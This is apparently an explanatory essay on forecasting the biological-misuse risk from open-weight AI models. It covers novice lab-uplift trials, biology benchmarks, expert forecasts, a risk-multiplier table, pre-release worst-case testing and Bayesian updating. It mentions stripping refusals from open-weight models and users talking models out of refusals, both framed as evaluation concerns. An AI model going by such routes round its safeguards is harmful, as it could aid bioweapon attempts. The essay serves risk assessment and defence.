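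The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who reached this choice had made it correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, but it shows how a computational error can look like a lack of practical skill.

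How much practical skill matters is still in dispute. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. By contrast, Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Those researchers already have the basic skills, so the finding is an imperfect guide to how much a novice would gain.

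Only another laboratory trial would settle the matter, and later trials have tended to measure something cheaper to test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on a trial in which 67 specialists judged 527 teams playing attackers. Overall, the uplift stayed below the paper's risk threshold, though it was slightly above the threshold for radiological weapons. Biological weapons caused the least concern. But specialists cannot tell from reading a plan whether its writers could carry it out.

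Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are quicker to run but become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions thought to matter most for real-world risk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, because tests built from the tidy images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

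### A worked example for Question B

The calculation starts from 0.15% a year for attacks and 2.0% for accidents. Question B is about what open release adds to a world that already has closed models, so the forecaster needs two sets of multipliers. Only the 1.3 multiplier below comes from a measurement, and the others are assumptions for illustration.

| Step | With closed and open models | With closed models only |
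|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| They obtain materials | × 1 | × 1 |
| They complete the laboratory work | × 1.3 | × 1.1 |
| They escape the police | × 1 | × 1 |
| The pathogen spreads | × 1 | × 1 |
| Annual risk from attacks | 0.29% | 0.20% |

Open release adds about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra epidemic every 1,100 years at a constant rate. The multiplier for the materials step stays at 1 because companies that sell DNA can refuse an order whichever model the customer used. The closed-only column has smaller multipliers because closed models refuse some but not all requests. Accidents stay at 2.0% in both columns.

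The risk from attacks with both kinds of model depends a good deal on the laboratory multiplier, running from 0.16% to 0.53% over the multiplier's 95% range. If better advice from 2026 models doubled success at the laboratory step again, the risk would be about 0.6%. The leading open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so they are probably now better than the models the novices used in 2025. A forecaster writing in December 2026 should therefore lean toward the upper part of the range.

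### What forecasters expected

Another way to adjust the base rate is to ask experts how much it would change under different assumptions. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in experiments.

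This fivefold rise is an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Adding those points to the pooled 2.2% is better than multiplying it by five, because multiplying would mostly scale up the risk of accidents. Adding gives a total of 3.4% instead of 11%.

In a separate scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards. The safeguards included a legal requirement for DNA companies to screen orders and customers, protection against users who try to talk a model out of its refusals, and a rule that the most capable models stay closed. The 0.4% therefore doesn't apply to a world where such models are openly released. Part of the 0.85-percentage-point difference comes from the screening, so it can't be used as the effect of open release either.

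The institute also collected forecasts of the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts from 77 people.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters thus expected far more practical help from the models than the trial found. Most participants in the earlier survey, however, had underestimated the models. They thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

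The two errors are compatible because one concerns benchmarks and the other concerns novices' work in the laboratory. A benchmark consists of clear questions, usually written by experts, with answers that a grader can check, and developers are good at improving models on such tasks. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise bad advice and then do the work by hand, and a failure at any step is enough to stop them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask. The virologists' forecast of 30% for people with only the internet also suggests that specialists forget how hard their own routine skills were to learn. Forecasters made their predictions about the trial after the news about o3, so some may have overcorrected.

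After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. The estimated risk therefore rose by much less than the fivefold gain in novices' success rate, as one would expect if novices' laboratory work is only one part of the path to an outbreak.

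### Worst-case tests before release

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If a trial finds a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards. The post adds that this works only for reversible releases. The developer of an open-weight model has to look for the worst case before release.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI staff acted as a capable attacker might, training the model further to make it as dangerous as they could, and compared the result with other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology questions. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could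 add a small amount to what open models offered in biology, and went ahead with it.

Testing an open-weight model with its refusals removed is better than testing it with them in place, since users can remove them. The test can still miss dangers that the developer's staff don't manage to bring out in the time available, or that emerge later if people who download the model connect it to better tools.

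In November 2026, the American developer Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judges Beam by whether it adds risk beyond what is already in circulation. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 open models compared scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam scored highest, but the top five were within one point of each other. Because every model passes so easily, the test is little help in deciding which release is dangerous. Reflection AI also scored refusals as wrong answers on several tests, which can understate what people could get from a modified copy.

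Reflection AI then ran a trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the Kimi K3 users. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, since one high scorer in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much the models helped.

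Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also uses a moving baseline, while Question B asks what both models add to a world with neither.

### Updating when nothing happens

Each release that passes without the feared harm should lower the estimate for the next one, and a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% per release and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen ten releases, one with the harm and nine without. That is Beta(1, 9). After *n* more releases and *k* harms, the estimate is

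(1 + *k*) / (10 + *n*).

Twenty releases without the harm bring it down to 1/30, or 3.3%. One harm among the twenty would leave it at 6.7%.

The estimate falls to 3.3% only if any harm would have become public. If only a share *d* of harms becomes public, a release with no publicly known harm has probability 1 − *dp* instead of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the true rate, so each such release lowers the estimate less. Past releases also count for less as capability rises, because a model that was too weak to cause the harm is poor evidence about one that is capable of it. The table does not count releases of models that were too weak.

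| Comparable releases | Harms that become public | Estimate after no known harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 3.3% |
| 20 | Half | 5.1% |
| 20 | One in ten | 8.5% |
| 5 | All | 6.7% |
| 5 | Half | 8.1% |

If only one harm in ten becomes public, twenty quiet releases hardly move the forecaster from 10%.

Each very recent release also counts as less than one fully observed release, because there has been little time for misuse to come to light. For earlier models this took 16 months on average, so gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 together counted as about one by early December 2026.

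Discounting old releases keeps the estimate near the starting rate but does not raise the estimate. If the next model can do something no earlier model could, the forecaster should apply the stepwise adjustment to the starting rate itself.

### Keeping a record for scoring

A forecaster should write down the exact question, the window's start and end dates, who will decide the answer, and what evidence they will use. For Question A, that includes what would count as proof that attackers used the model. The decision date should fall well after the window closes, because investigations are slow and many true cases will otherwise be recorded as "no". Cases that remain unclear need their own label and a review date.

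The record should also contain the classes, their weights, the multiplier for each step and the assumed share of harms that become public. If the forecast fails, these entries make it easier to find which part was wrong. Later revisions should be added beside the original, with the date and the reason, and never replace it.

The Brier score works well for the first half of Question A. For rarer events, a logarithmic score is better at exposing estimates that are too low. For a forecast *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.014 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.00008 under the Brier score. Even so, it would take hundreds of such questions to tell that forecaster from a better one.

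For Question B, the forecaster has to score predictions about the steps, because waiting for hundreds of epidemics is not possible. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would test those predictions within months. The researchers ranked respondents using a score that rewards ranges for being both narrow and right. The best fifth had put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.18%, somewhat below the overall median, though skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

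Forecasters can never check their answer to the second half of Question B, because that half compares the actual world with one in which developers kept their models closed. They can score the multipliers used in the estimate, but not the estimated difference between the two worlds.
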